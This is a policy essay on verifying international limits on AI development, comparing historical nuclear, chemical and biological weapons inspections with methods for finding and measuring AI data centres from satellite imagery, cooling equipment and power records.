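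The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, the team they sent to find the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

The 2003 finding deserved far more confidence than the clean reports of the 1980s. By then, inspectors knew the old program's staff, suppliers and buildings, so they knew what a new one would probably need. They were also checking specific claims from governments that believed a new program existed, and the claims kept failing those checks.

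But Iraq had deceived inspectors before, and its critics wanted proof that the weapons were gone, which even an honest government with poor records could not easily have provided. Prior beliefs mattered too. By the formula given earlier, an official who was 90 percent sure that Iraq had a secret program would still put the chance at 47 percent after a search found nothing, even if the search had a 90 percent chance of detecting an existing program. More inspections might have persuaded such an official, but ElBaradei's inspectors ran out of time. An AI inspectorate could also reach the right answer and fail to prevent a war, unless the governments most likely to doubt it have agreed beforehand on what evidence they would accept.

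### Iran

Iran built secret nuclear plants while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group publicly identified two, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. US intelligence may have already told the IAEA about them, and Baker finds the case for this compelling. The IAEA reported in 2003 that Iran had been working on centrifuges for 18 years. In 2009 Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, built into a mountain at Fordow, reportedly only after learning that Western intelligence had found it.

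Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The investigations in Iran, Syria and North Korea began mainly because of intelligence tips. In Iraq, the agency was using special powers from the Security Council. Its routine procedures did not provide the original lead in any of the four states. In Syria, the agency did not conclude that a building had "very likely" been a reactor until several years after Israel bombed it.

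A government can dismiss a foreign spy's claim as a lie, but it is much harder to explain away uranium particles that inspectors find on a wall. Around 2019 and 2020, inspectors took samples at suspected Iranian sites and found processed uranium that Iran has struggled to explain. The IAEA (2025) judged that three of the locations had belonged to an organized, undeclared program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had cleaned up sites, but traces remained more than 15 years later.

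The agency knows much less about what Iran is doing now. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops where it makes centrifuges. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Another war began on February 28, 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated June 4, reports that of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, inspectors had recently been able to visit only those at the Bushehr power plant.

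When the 2025 attacks began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. At that level, it would contain about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified almost all of it, but the IAEA can no longer say how much there is or where. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) complained that the IAEA's June report did not discuss other possible storage sites, including Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz.

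Iran had declared one of the missing plants, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, to the IAEA on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran's envoy replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Iran's state-run Press TV.

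Failure to find an Iranian bomb program is now very weak evidence that none exists, though none of this shows that Iran is building a bomb. Seals and cameras let inspectors rely on an old measurement for as long as the record is unbroken. Once it breaks, they have to measure everything again, and may be unable to reconstruct what happened during the gap. Bombing damaged Iran's known plants and ended most of the inspections that could have shown what survived. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft would also permit bombing AI infrastructure.

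### Three inspections or seven

Governments have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In the 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgments about acceptable uncertainty rather than the work of technical experts.

The difference between three and seven inspections was still substantial. Suppose seismometers recorded 50 doubtful tremors a year, and five were secret tests. Inspectors who chose three tremors at random would have a 28 percent chance of investigating at least one of the tests. With seven inspections, the chance would be 55 percent. If only one tremor were a test, the chances would be 6 and 14 percent. Inspectors could improve the odds by picking the most suspicious tremors, but neither side's number would have guaranteed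 catching a careful cheat.

More inspections would also have created more opportunities for espionage. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. Daley expects AI agreements to face a similar trade-off, because evidence detailed enough to reassure a rival may reveal valuable secrets.

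Better sensors have since made nuclear verification easier. A network of about 300 stations now monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The treaty it was built to verify, which bans all nuclear explosions, has still not entered into force.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Baker is cautiously optimistic about applying this experience to AI, at least to training that needs very large numbers of specialized chips. Nuclear inspectors have worked in private companies as well as state facilities, protected commercial secrets and tracked materials with peaceful uses. Baker estimates that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The IAEA's verification budget in 2022 was around $150 million.

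This optimism depends on conditions that nobody has fully met. Engineers would need to develop secure, affordable ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing the owner's data. Governments would also need to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand later.

Some physical differences make AI much harder to inspect than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are relatively rare, they emit radiation, and processing them leaves particles behind. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. If a covert project moves its chips out of a warehouse, an inspector who arrives a month later can't swab the walls for traces of a training run. Inspectors can also measure whether uranium is suitable for a power station or a bomb, but the same chip can run both permitted and forbidden programs.

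Discovering an unknown data center would also prove less than discovering a hidden enrichment plant. States rarely have an innocent reason to hide an enrichment plant, so finding one is strong evidence of a violation. But companies buy AI chips by the million for lawful work, so an unknown data center is probably lawful. If an agreement required owners to report every site above a certain size, as the Additional Protocol does for centrifuge factories, failing to report one would itself be suspicious.

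AI should be easier to verify in one respect, because chips come from far fewer places than uranium and the equipment to process it. Inspectors might be able to track chips from the factory, which would make finding them later less important.

The IAEA's goals would be difficult to copy for AI. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, so the agency can use the same 8 kg threshold for decades, but a limit on chips would soon be out of date. Checking every three months could also be too slow, because by the earlier estimate, 500,000 hidden H100s could match Grok 4's training compute in about a month.

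Baker also gives reasons to think that few successful nuclear programs remain secret. States want a bomb partly for prestige and deterrence, which both require others to know about it. A change of government can also expose an old program. The first reason may not apply to AI, because a state could use a system for research or cyberattacks without revealing that it exists.

The strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. The first comprehensive safeguards agreements date from the early 1970s, and the Additional Protocol followed about 25 years later, after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. Baker takes this as a reason to start with a modest system for verifying AI and improve it. That seems sensible if early failures are survivable, as the one in Iraq was. With AI, the first covert project that inspectors miss could cause a catastrophe.

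## What chemical and biological weapons inspections found and missed

Nuclear inspectors can track a rare material that leaves traces. Chemical and biological weapons are harder to look for because ordinary factories and laboratories use much of the same equipment and many of the same ingredients. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 without creating an inspectorate. Their 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons set up one of the most intrusive inspection systems in any treaty. At least one member of each treaty kept a large secret weapons program.

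### How the chemical weapons ban works

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. By November 2025 it had 193 members, and four countries remained outside the convention.

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons it has and the plants that made them, and destroy them while inspectors watch. It must also declare civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Chlorine, for example, is banned as a weapon but legal for treating water, so an inspector who finds a tank of it learns little about whether its owner is breaking the rules.

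Routine inspections, which the American Chemical Society describes as cooperative visits, check whether declarations are correct. Between April 1997 and June 2014, OPCW inspectors carried out more than 5,500 inspections and visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and 241 for 2027, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Even at the higher rate, inspectors would need about 20 years to visit 5,000 sites once, though they go more often to the plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals.

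The work on declared chemical weapons has been a success. Eight states declared stockpiles totalling about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agent. The United States destroyed the last of its share in July 2023, and the OPCW had then verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. However, this total includes only what states chose to report.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any party demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in another party's territory. The accused state can't refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

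The state can wait up to 108 hours after a short-notice inspection team arrives before letting it inside the site, so the owner could have five days from the first warning. Inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time, which helps if the evidence is a production line. It would help much less with AI, because an owner can delete a model and its training records in minutes without removing anything from the site.

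### The inspection nobody has asked for

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes something similar for AI, an international search warrant that a government could not refuse.

States have had reasons to request challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it and Iran denied the charge, but the United States never asked inspectors to settle the matter. In 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. One target was a research center at Barzah, which OPCW inspectors had visited in November 2017 and where they had reported nothing inconsistent with the convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons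 Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead of bombing.

In the latest case, Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan in 2025 to explain allegations that it had used chemical weapons, under a milder procedure in the same article of the convention. The Washington Post later obtained videos, documents and messages indicating that the Sudanese authorities had built a secret stock of chlorine weapons, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). In November 2026 the Executive Council was still considering the matter, and the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, had offered technical help and was asking states to share what they knew. OPCW officials cannot open an investigation until a member makes a sufficiently substantiated request.

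Governments have several reasons not to demand an inspection. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about a site, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. If inspectors find nothing, the accused government will claim that they have cleared it, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. The power to demand inspections may deter some cheating, but it has never detected any because no government has used it, so it adds little to the probability of detection.

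An AI agreement could make such visits politically easier by making them routine. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases, without having to accuse the other of anything. No treaty has yet applied such a quota to undeclared sites anywhere in a country, and doing so would also give each side a regular opportunity to spy.

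### Syria

Inspectors formally had even stronger powers in Syria. Bashar al-Assad's government denied having a chemical weapons program until April 2013. That August, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Syria joined the convention in September, under threat of American air strikes. The OPCW and the UN Security Council then gave inspectors "immediate and unfettered access to any place" in the country, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024).

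Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. A joint OPCW and UN mission shipped them out of the country during a civil war, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

But destroying everything on Syria's list could not show that the list was complete. In 2014, a team of OPCW specialists began comparing the declaration with documents, interviews and samples, and found discrepancies. Syria amended the declaration more than a dozen times in the following years. An amendment could close one gap, but it also confirmed that the previous version had been wrong. The specialists raised 26 issues in all, and 19 were still open in May 2026.

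The attacks also continued. In 2017 Syrian forces used sarin against the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the OPCW and the UN eventually attributed nine chemical attacks to the Syrian military. The OPCW's director-general said, "Chemical weapons can only be used if they are possessed." The sarin attacks were much better evidence of a hidden program than the chlorine attacks, because chlorine is easy to buy.

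In 2020 OPCW officials formally accused a member state, Syria, of using chemical weapons for the first time, over attacks in March 2017, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind those attacks. Syria declared neither, refused to admit the investigators who were identifying perpetrators, and barred one of the lead experts working on its declaration. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere, but could do little with it once the government stopped cooperating. The OPCW cut its presence in Syria and the associated costs by more than 80 percent between 2018 and 2023.

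Assad fell on December 8, 2024, and the new government promised to help the inspectors. Interviews and documents soon confirmed that Assad's government had deliberately left many important elements out of its declaration. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the chemical weapons program, according to *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and judged that Syria may have been required to declare at least four of them. Syria declared 87 percent of its sites if those four were the only ones it left out, but only about a fifth if all the suspected locations count.

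In May 2026, 17 months after Syria's government fell, inspectors recovered more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs from undeclared sites in the north and center of the country, according to Abdulghany (2026), in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Syria declared 42 of the bombs and destroyed them in August. The OPCW had not verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

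Even with a willing government, inspectors may never establish the full extent of Syria's chemical weapons program. The Syrian authorities reported 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo, which disappeared before anyone could account for them. Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, and the threat of attacks forced OPCW staff to leave the country for several weeks in the spring of 2026. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he does not expect a 100 percent accurate declaration.

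Deutsch (2026) reported in November, in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, that the OPCW was also missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause its destruction work in Syria.

The OPCW's inspectors never declared Syria free of chemical weapons, and they told governments for more than a decade that its declaration was incomplete. They did better than the nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991, who had not known that anything was missing. But the OPCW's inspectors could not say where Syria's missing weapons were, and their knowledge that the weapons existed did not stop Syria from using them. An AI inspectorate could end up in the same position if it knew from its records that 50,000 chips were missing but not which building to search.

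### The Soviet biological program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of violating it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on vaccines and other civilian products, and some of that work was real. By some estimates, the whole program, including the military laboratories, employed up to about 60,000 people, around half of them at Biopreparat. Managers told workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs, and gave many of them a cover story that the research was defensive or medical.

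Western governments had one big clue, an anthrax outbreak that began in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed more than 60 people. The United States publicly said in 1980 that it suspected an accident at a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. Outsiders could not collect the evidence against this explanation until 13 years after the outbreak, in 1992, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and Meselson was able to lead a team to the city. The team mapped where the victims had been during the day and found that most had been along a narrow line downwind of the laboratory, which showed that the meat explanation was false.

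Insiders exposed the secret Soviet biological weapons program. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a program far larger than Western intelligence had imagined. American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with his account, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The experts saw equipment and buildings that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts restricted access and had explanations ready for everything they saw. Without Pasechnik's information, the experts would hardly have known where to go or what to ask.

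Another insider, Biopreparat's former deputy head Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992. He later wrote that he had believed for years that the Americans had a secret program too, until a visit to American sites in December 1991 showed otherwise. The United States had ended its offensive program in 1969, but the convention gave Soviet scientists no way to check, so they could tell themselves that they were only keeping up.

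President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992, and Russia agreed to further visits. Foreign inspectors visited some of the civilian institutes before the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s. They have never entered the main military laboratories, so nobody outside Russia can confirm that the whole program ended.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group with about 10,000 followers in Japan, more in Russia, and several profitable businesses. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. From about 1990 the group tried and failed to make biological weapons, then turned to sarin. On March 20, 1995, members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

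The authorities had plenty of warnings. In November 1989 a lawyer campaigning against the group disappeared with his wife and baby son, and an Aum badge turned up in their apartment. Members had murdered all three. In 1993 an Australian court fined two members for carrying dangerous chemicals on a passenger flight. In June 1994 sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving Aum. The next month, villagers near the group's main compound at Kamikuishiki complained of foul smells. By November police had soil from the area with sarin residue in it, and the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported this on January 1, 1995.

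Police had several reasons for not acting. Aum was a legally registered religion, and they were wary of appearing to persecute one, given Japan's history of doing so before 1945. Each prefecture had its own police force, so three different forces were responsible for the disappearance, the Matsumoto attack and the compound. At Matsumoto, police spent months suspecting a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims. Japan also had no law against making sarin until after the subway attack. US Senate investigators found in 1995 that American intelligence had not considered the group dangerous before the attack.

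A rough calculation shows how much it mattered that the clues were kept apart. Suppose the chance that any given religious group was making nerve agent was one in 100,000, and that each of three independent clues was 20 times as likely to appear for a group that was making it as for one that wasn't. An officer who knew of only one clue would put the chance at 0.02 percent and reasonably do nothing. Knowing all three would raise it to about 7 percent, easily enough to justify an investigation.

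The newspaper story prompted Aum to destroy chemicals and disguise its factory. Police planned to raid the group's sites on March 22, but they were too slow. Members learned that a raid was coming and attacked the subway on March 20, hoping to disrupt the police. Detecting a covert AI project could create a similar danger if its owner learned of the discovery and decided to use the system early.

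### What AI projects have in common with these cases

The table compares the three programs. The numbers of people are rough, and the last column depends on whether one counts from the first suspicion or from solid proof.

| Program | Physical footprint | People involved | Civilian cover | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's undeclared weapons | Possibly more than 100 sites, some with only stored munitions | Not publicly known | Little, except for chlorine | More than 12 years from the declaration to the 2026 find, but doubted from 2014 |
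| Soviet biological weapons | Dozens of institutes and factories | Tens of thousands | Vaccines and other real products | About 17 years from the ban to Pasechnik's defection, with public suspicion from 1980 |
| Aum Shinrikyo | One main compound with a purpose-built factory | Probably dozens with real knowledge | A religion and its companies | About five years |

The Soviet program had the largest workforce of the three, yet it stayed hidden for longer than Aum's, which had the smallest. The Soviet state controlled its borders, its press and the careers of its scientists, while Aum had neighbors who could complain to a newspaper. Three cases prove little, but they are a reason not to assume that a government's AI project would leak just because thousands of people worked on it.

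AI research most closely resembles the work inside the Soviet institutes. The researchers have ordinary civilian skills, permitted and forbidden work can look the same, and inspectors can learn almost nothing from the buildings. AI research may leave even less physical evidence, since much of it needs only a handful of chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He concludes that AI research appears harder to detect than past weapons programs because only its chips and data centers leave a notable physical trace.

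A large AI data center is more like one of the big Soviet factories, or a declared chemical plant. Its owner can't easily hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city, but can lie about what happens inside. American satellites had photographed several Soviet biological sites long before Pasechnik defected, but analysts could not tell from the pictures what the factories were for. Finding a data center is therefore easier than learning its purpose, for which inspectors would still need either access or an insider.

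Growth may expose a secret research project. Aum attracted complaints and contaminated the soil when it moved from a laboratory to a factory. AI researchers face a milder version of this problem because, as Scher notes, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Anyone who wants to be sure of a new method eventually has to test it on far more chips, which makes the project easier to detect.

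The Soviet case is less reassuring about whether insiders would expose a secret AI project. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI research, which is few enough to keep track of. But a covert project could leave much of the work to AI systems, which are harder to find than human researchers. It might then employ only a few dozen people, with no guarantee that any of them would defect as Pasechnik did.

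## Looking for AI data centers from outside

Governments have long watched one another's weapons sites with their own satellites, sensors and intercepted signals. Arms-control negotiators call these methods national technical means. The methods do not require the site owner's consent, so they are an obvious way to look for undeclared AI data centers. Private researchers already do similar work with commercial satellite images and public records. They can measure a large data center quite well once they know where it is, but almost all the sites they have measured belong to companies that were not trying to hide them.

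### What shows on the outside

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large site needs bulky cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling units on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

Cooling is the most useful clue, but mainly at large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts (MW). A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents reaches that level and fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building stands out. Smaller data centers use the same kinds of chillers as hospitals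 and supermarkets. Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

Electricity records can also help identify data centers, because a data center draws almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, so a steady load is only a reason to look more closely.

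In the United States, data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. Local governments often put the permit documents online, where they may list the number and size of the generators, the address and the owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, so their suppliers' documents could also reveal an unknown site.

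Only satellites work without help from the country concerned. Utilities hold the electricity records, local officials hold the permits, and a country can refuse to let foreign aircraft fly over it. The other sources could expose a company hiding a project from its own government, but they are much less useful when the government itself is hiding it.

### From cooling fans to a number of chips

Epoch AI's researchers usually begin their search for data centers with company announcements, news stories, social media posts and existing databases. After The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they looked through satellite images of Madison County and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and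 Microsoft sites.

Next they identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure the fans. They used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

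They then estimate the IT power, which is the electricity that reaches the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. A second formula turns power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server and network overhead)

A building with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips if each chip draws 1 kW and the overhead factor is 1.74, which Epoch AI uses for many servers. Those chips would amount to about 144,000 H100-equivalents if each performs like 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's recent ones do, but about 44,000 if each has 0.76 of an H100's performance, like Huawei's Ascend 910C.

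The type of chip therefore matters as much as the cooling, and satellite images don't show it. Unless the owner has revealed it, Epoch AI infers the type from estimates of which chips each company has recently bought. A covert project's purchases would be missing from those estimates or listed under another owner.

Based on the specifications, a data center's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the cooling model estimates. In practice, the model's estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other evidence. But Epoch AI adjusted the model partly to fit those values, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. The standard Amazon data center has no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't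 cover it.

Other evidence can catch such mistakes. At SpaceX's Colossus 2, a securities filing implied at least 830 MW of server power. According to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW. Earlier, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* had counted 119 chillers at the site in August 2025 and estimated that they could cool about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

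### How much the surveys have found

In November 2025, Epoch AI's survey covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. This is fast progress, especially since the total was also growing. But at 46 percent coverage, the survey would have missed almost 11 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed in May.

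Epoch AI's coverage could understate or overstate the chance of detecting a covert data center. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so a determined inspectorate with the same tools could find many more. But most of Epoch AI's searches start from something that an owner or a journalist has published, and a covert project would try to keep such information from being published. Epoch AI also warns that it can miss sites below 100 MW, which could together hold a significant amount of compute.

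A broader survey shows that public records reveal little about what data centers do. For *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centers to estimate their emissions. They found direct evidence of AI use at only 181, fewer than 2 percent. They treated the lack of evidence at the other sites as a failure to observe rather than a sign that no AI ran there, and used features such as power and cooling to judge which of those sites probably ran AI.

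An inspectorate would need the same caution. Xie and colleagues placed 67 percent of the AI capacity they identified for 2024 in the United States. Much of the world's AI capacity is there, but American companies and local governments also publish unusually detailed records, which make data centers easier to find, so the true share may be lower.

### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

China publishes less, so Huawei's data center at Horinger is a better test. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution images of the campus and found three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the north zone had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so they probably did not contain powerful AI chips. That left four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

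The images also held clues about which buildings were running. One seemed to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, colored "ghosts" around the fans indicated that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also mentions cars parked outside one building. By August 2026, three of the four were operating. A local government announced in September that the fourth had passed a completion filing, and Epoch AI expects it to open in December.

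Epoch AI assumed that about 76 percent of the racks were full, the reported rate for the area, and estimated the three buildings' IT power at 170 MW. Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and use, that the buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

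This is precise enough to show that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2, but not to check a declaration. If Huawei declared 81,000 H100-equivalents and kept another 40,000 in the same buildings, the total would still be inside the interval. Inspectors would have to go inside and count the chips to find the undeclared ones.

Horinger was also publicly known, since construction began in October 2023 after an official ceremony. The case shows that outsiders can measure a known Chinese site, which is easier than finding a secret one. Cottier and Bye did search widely across China's main data center regions, and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One of them, in Ulanqab, has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) identifies ByteDance, which owns TikTok, only as the possible owner of the chips.

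Ulanqab is also difficult to monitor because so much is being built there. In *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, Tan, Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) cite a local report of 22 data center projects in one industrial zone, with nearly 30,000 construction workers. At the campus they toured, the builders had finished the first 120 MW within a year, using a cooling design without central chillers. Analysts who count chillers will have to keep adjusting their methods to such designs, and it helps if someone can visit.

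### The same computing with less power

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be hard to miss in power records today. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that it would draw about 150 MW, of which the chips themselves would use only 70 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, which implies 120 MW for 100,000. A reasonable middle value is 140 MW.

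They also cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate, new chips would be about 4.1 times as efficient after three years (1.6³) and could provide the same computing capacity with about 34 MW. After five and a half years, new chips would need only about 10 MW, the level at which satellite detection starts to fail.

There are far more data centers around 34 MW than around 140 MW. Scher and Thiergart use a central estimate of roughly 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and most data center power was going to ordinary computing when they wrote. Monitors could ask every owner for an explanation, but some of these buildings house classified government networks, and states would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitors should track both chips and buildings, but rely mainly on tracking chips.

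The calculation assumes that the covert project can get new chips. If an agreement prevented that, the project would have to rely on its old chips, which would draw as much power as ever. Less efficient chips are also easier to detect. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, not counting cooling, which Teague and colleagues estimate is around 40 percent more than H100s use. Good control of the chip supply would therefore keep satellites and power records useful for longer.

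### Under the sea or under the ground

Teague and colleagues concluded that a rich state could probably train a model on 100,000 H100s in a covert data center on the seabed, but only with great expense and delay. Maintenance would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common repairs need someone on site.

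Heat sensors would probably not detect a working underwater site except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would do slightly better, but analysts would struggle to tell a data center from other marine equipment. Satellites would be most useful during construction, because few shipyards could make the capsules and only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables. Repair trips might also reveal a site. Members of an agreement could also allow microphones or underwater drones in one another's waters.

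Teague and colleagues consider data centers that are underground or disguised as ordinary industrial buildings a more likely concern than underwater ones. They may be easier to detect once they are running, but building them attracts less attention.

Construction is often the best time to find a hidden site, so monitors need good coverage before an agreement takes effect as well as after. Analysts can fill some gaps with archived satellite images, which can show when a suspicious building went up. A yearly search could miss the whole construction phase. Colossus 2 went from the purchase of a warehouse to about 200 MW of cooling in six months.

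### Training spread over small sites

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found that developers could spread a large training run over many small sites at extra cost. The finding is partly an extrapolation, since the largest published run of the kind Rahman modelled used only about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. But the methods are improving, so an agreement meant to last for years should allow for them.

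Rahman recommends four countermeasures. The first is a chip registry that can also verify the chips' locations. The second is for governments to reward and protect whistleblowers, who could be especially valuable against a project with many sites because it needs more people to install and maintain the equipment. The third is to require owners to register clusters based on limits for memory as well as computing speed, which Rahman estimates would raise the cost of an illegal training run of 10²⁵ FLOP by roughly half. The fourth is challenge inspections, since evidence from one site could expose the others.

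Rahman rates the registry and the whistleblower programs as highly effective against companies and other private groups, but rates none of the four measures as highly effective against states. Rahman advises against monitoring internet traffic because it would hardly work, and against limiting internet speeds because that would burden everyone else far too much.

### How much a clean search can rule out

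The value of a satellite search that finds nothing depends on the size of the hidden site. The table starts from a 20 percent chance that a covert project exists. The detection probabilities are illustrative and roughly fit Koopmanschap and Barten's judgments. The times assume H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, as before.

| Hidden site, in H100-equivalents | Time to match Grok 4's training compute | Assumed detection probability | Chance of a project after a clean search | Evidence of absence |
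|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | Less than 5 months | 90% | 2.4% | Strong |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 5 months to 4 years | 30% | 15% | Weak |
| Fewer than 10,000 | More than 4 years | 5% | 19% | Almost none |

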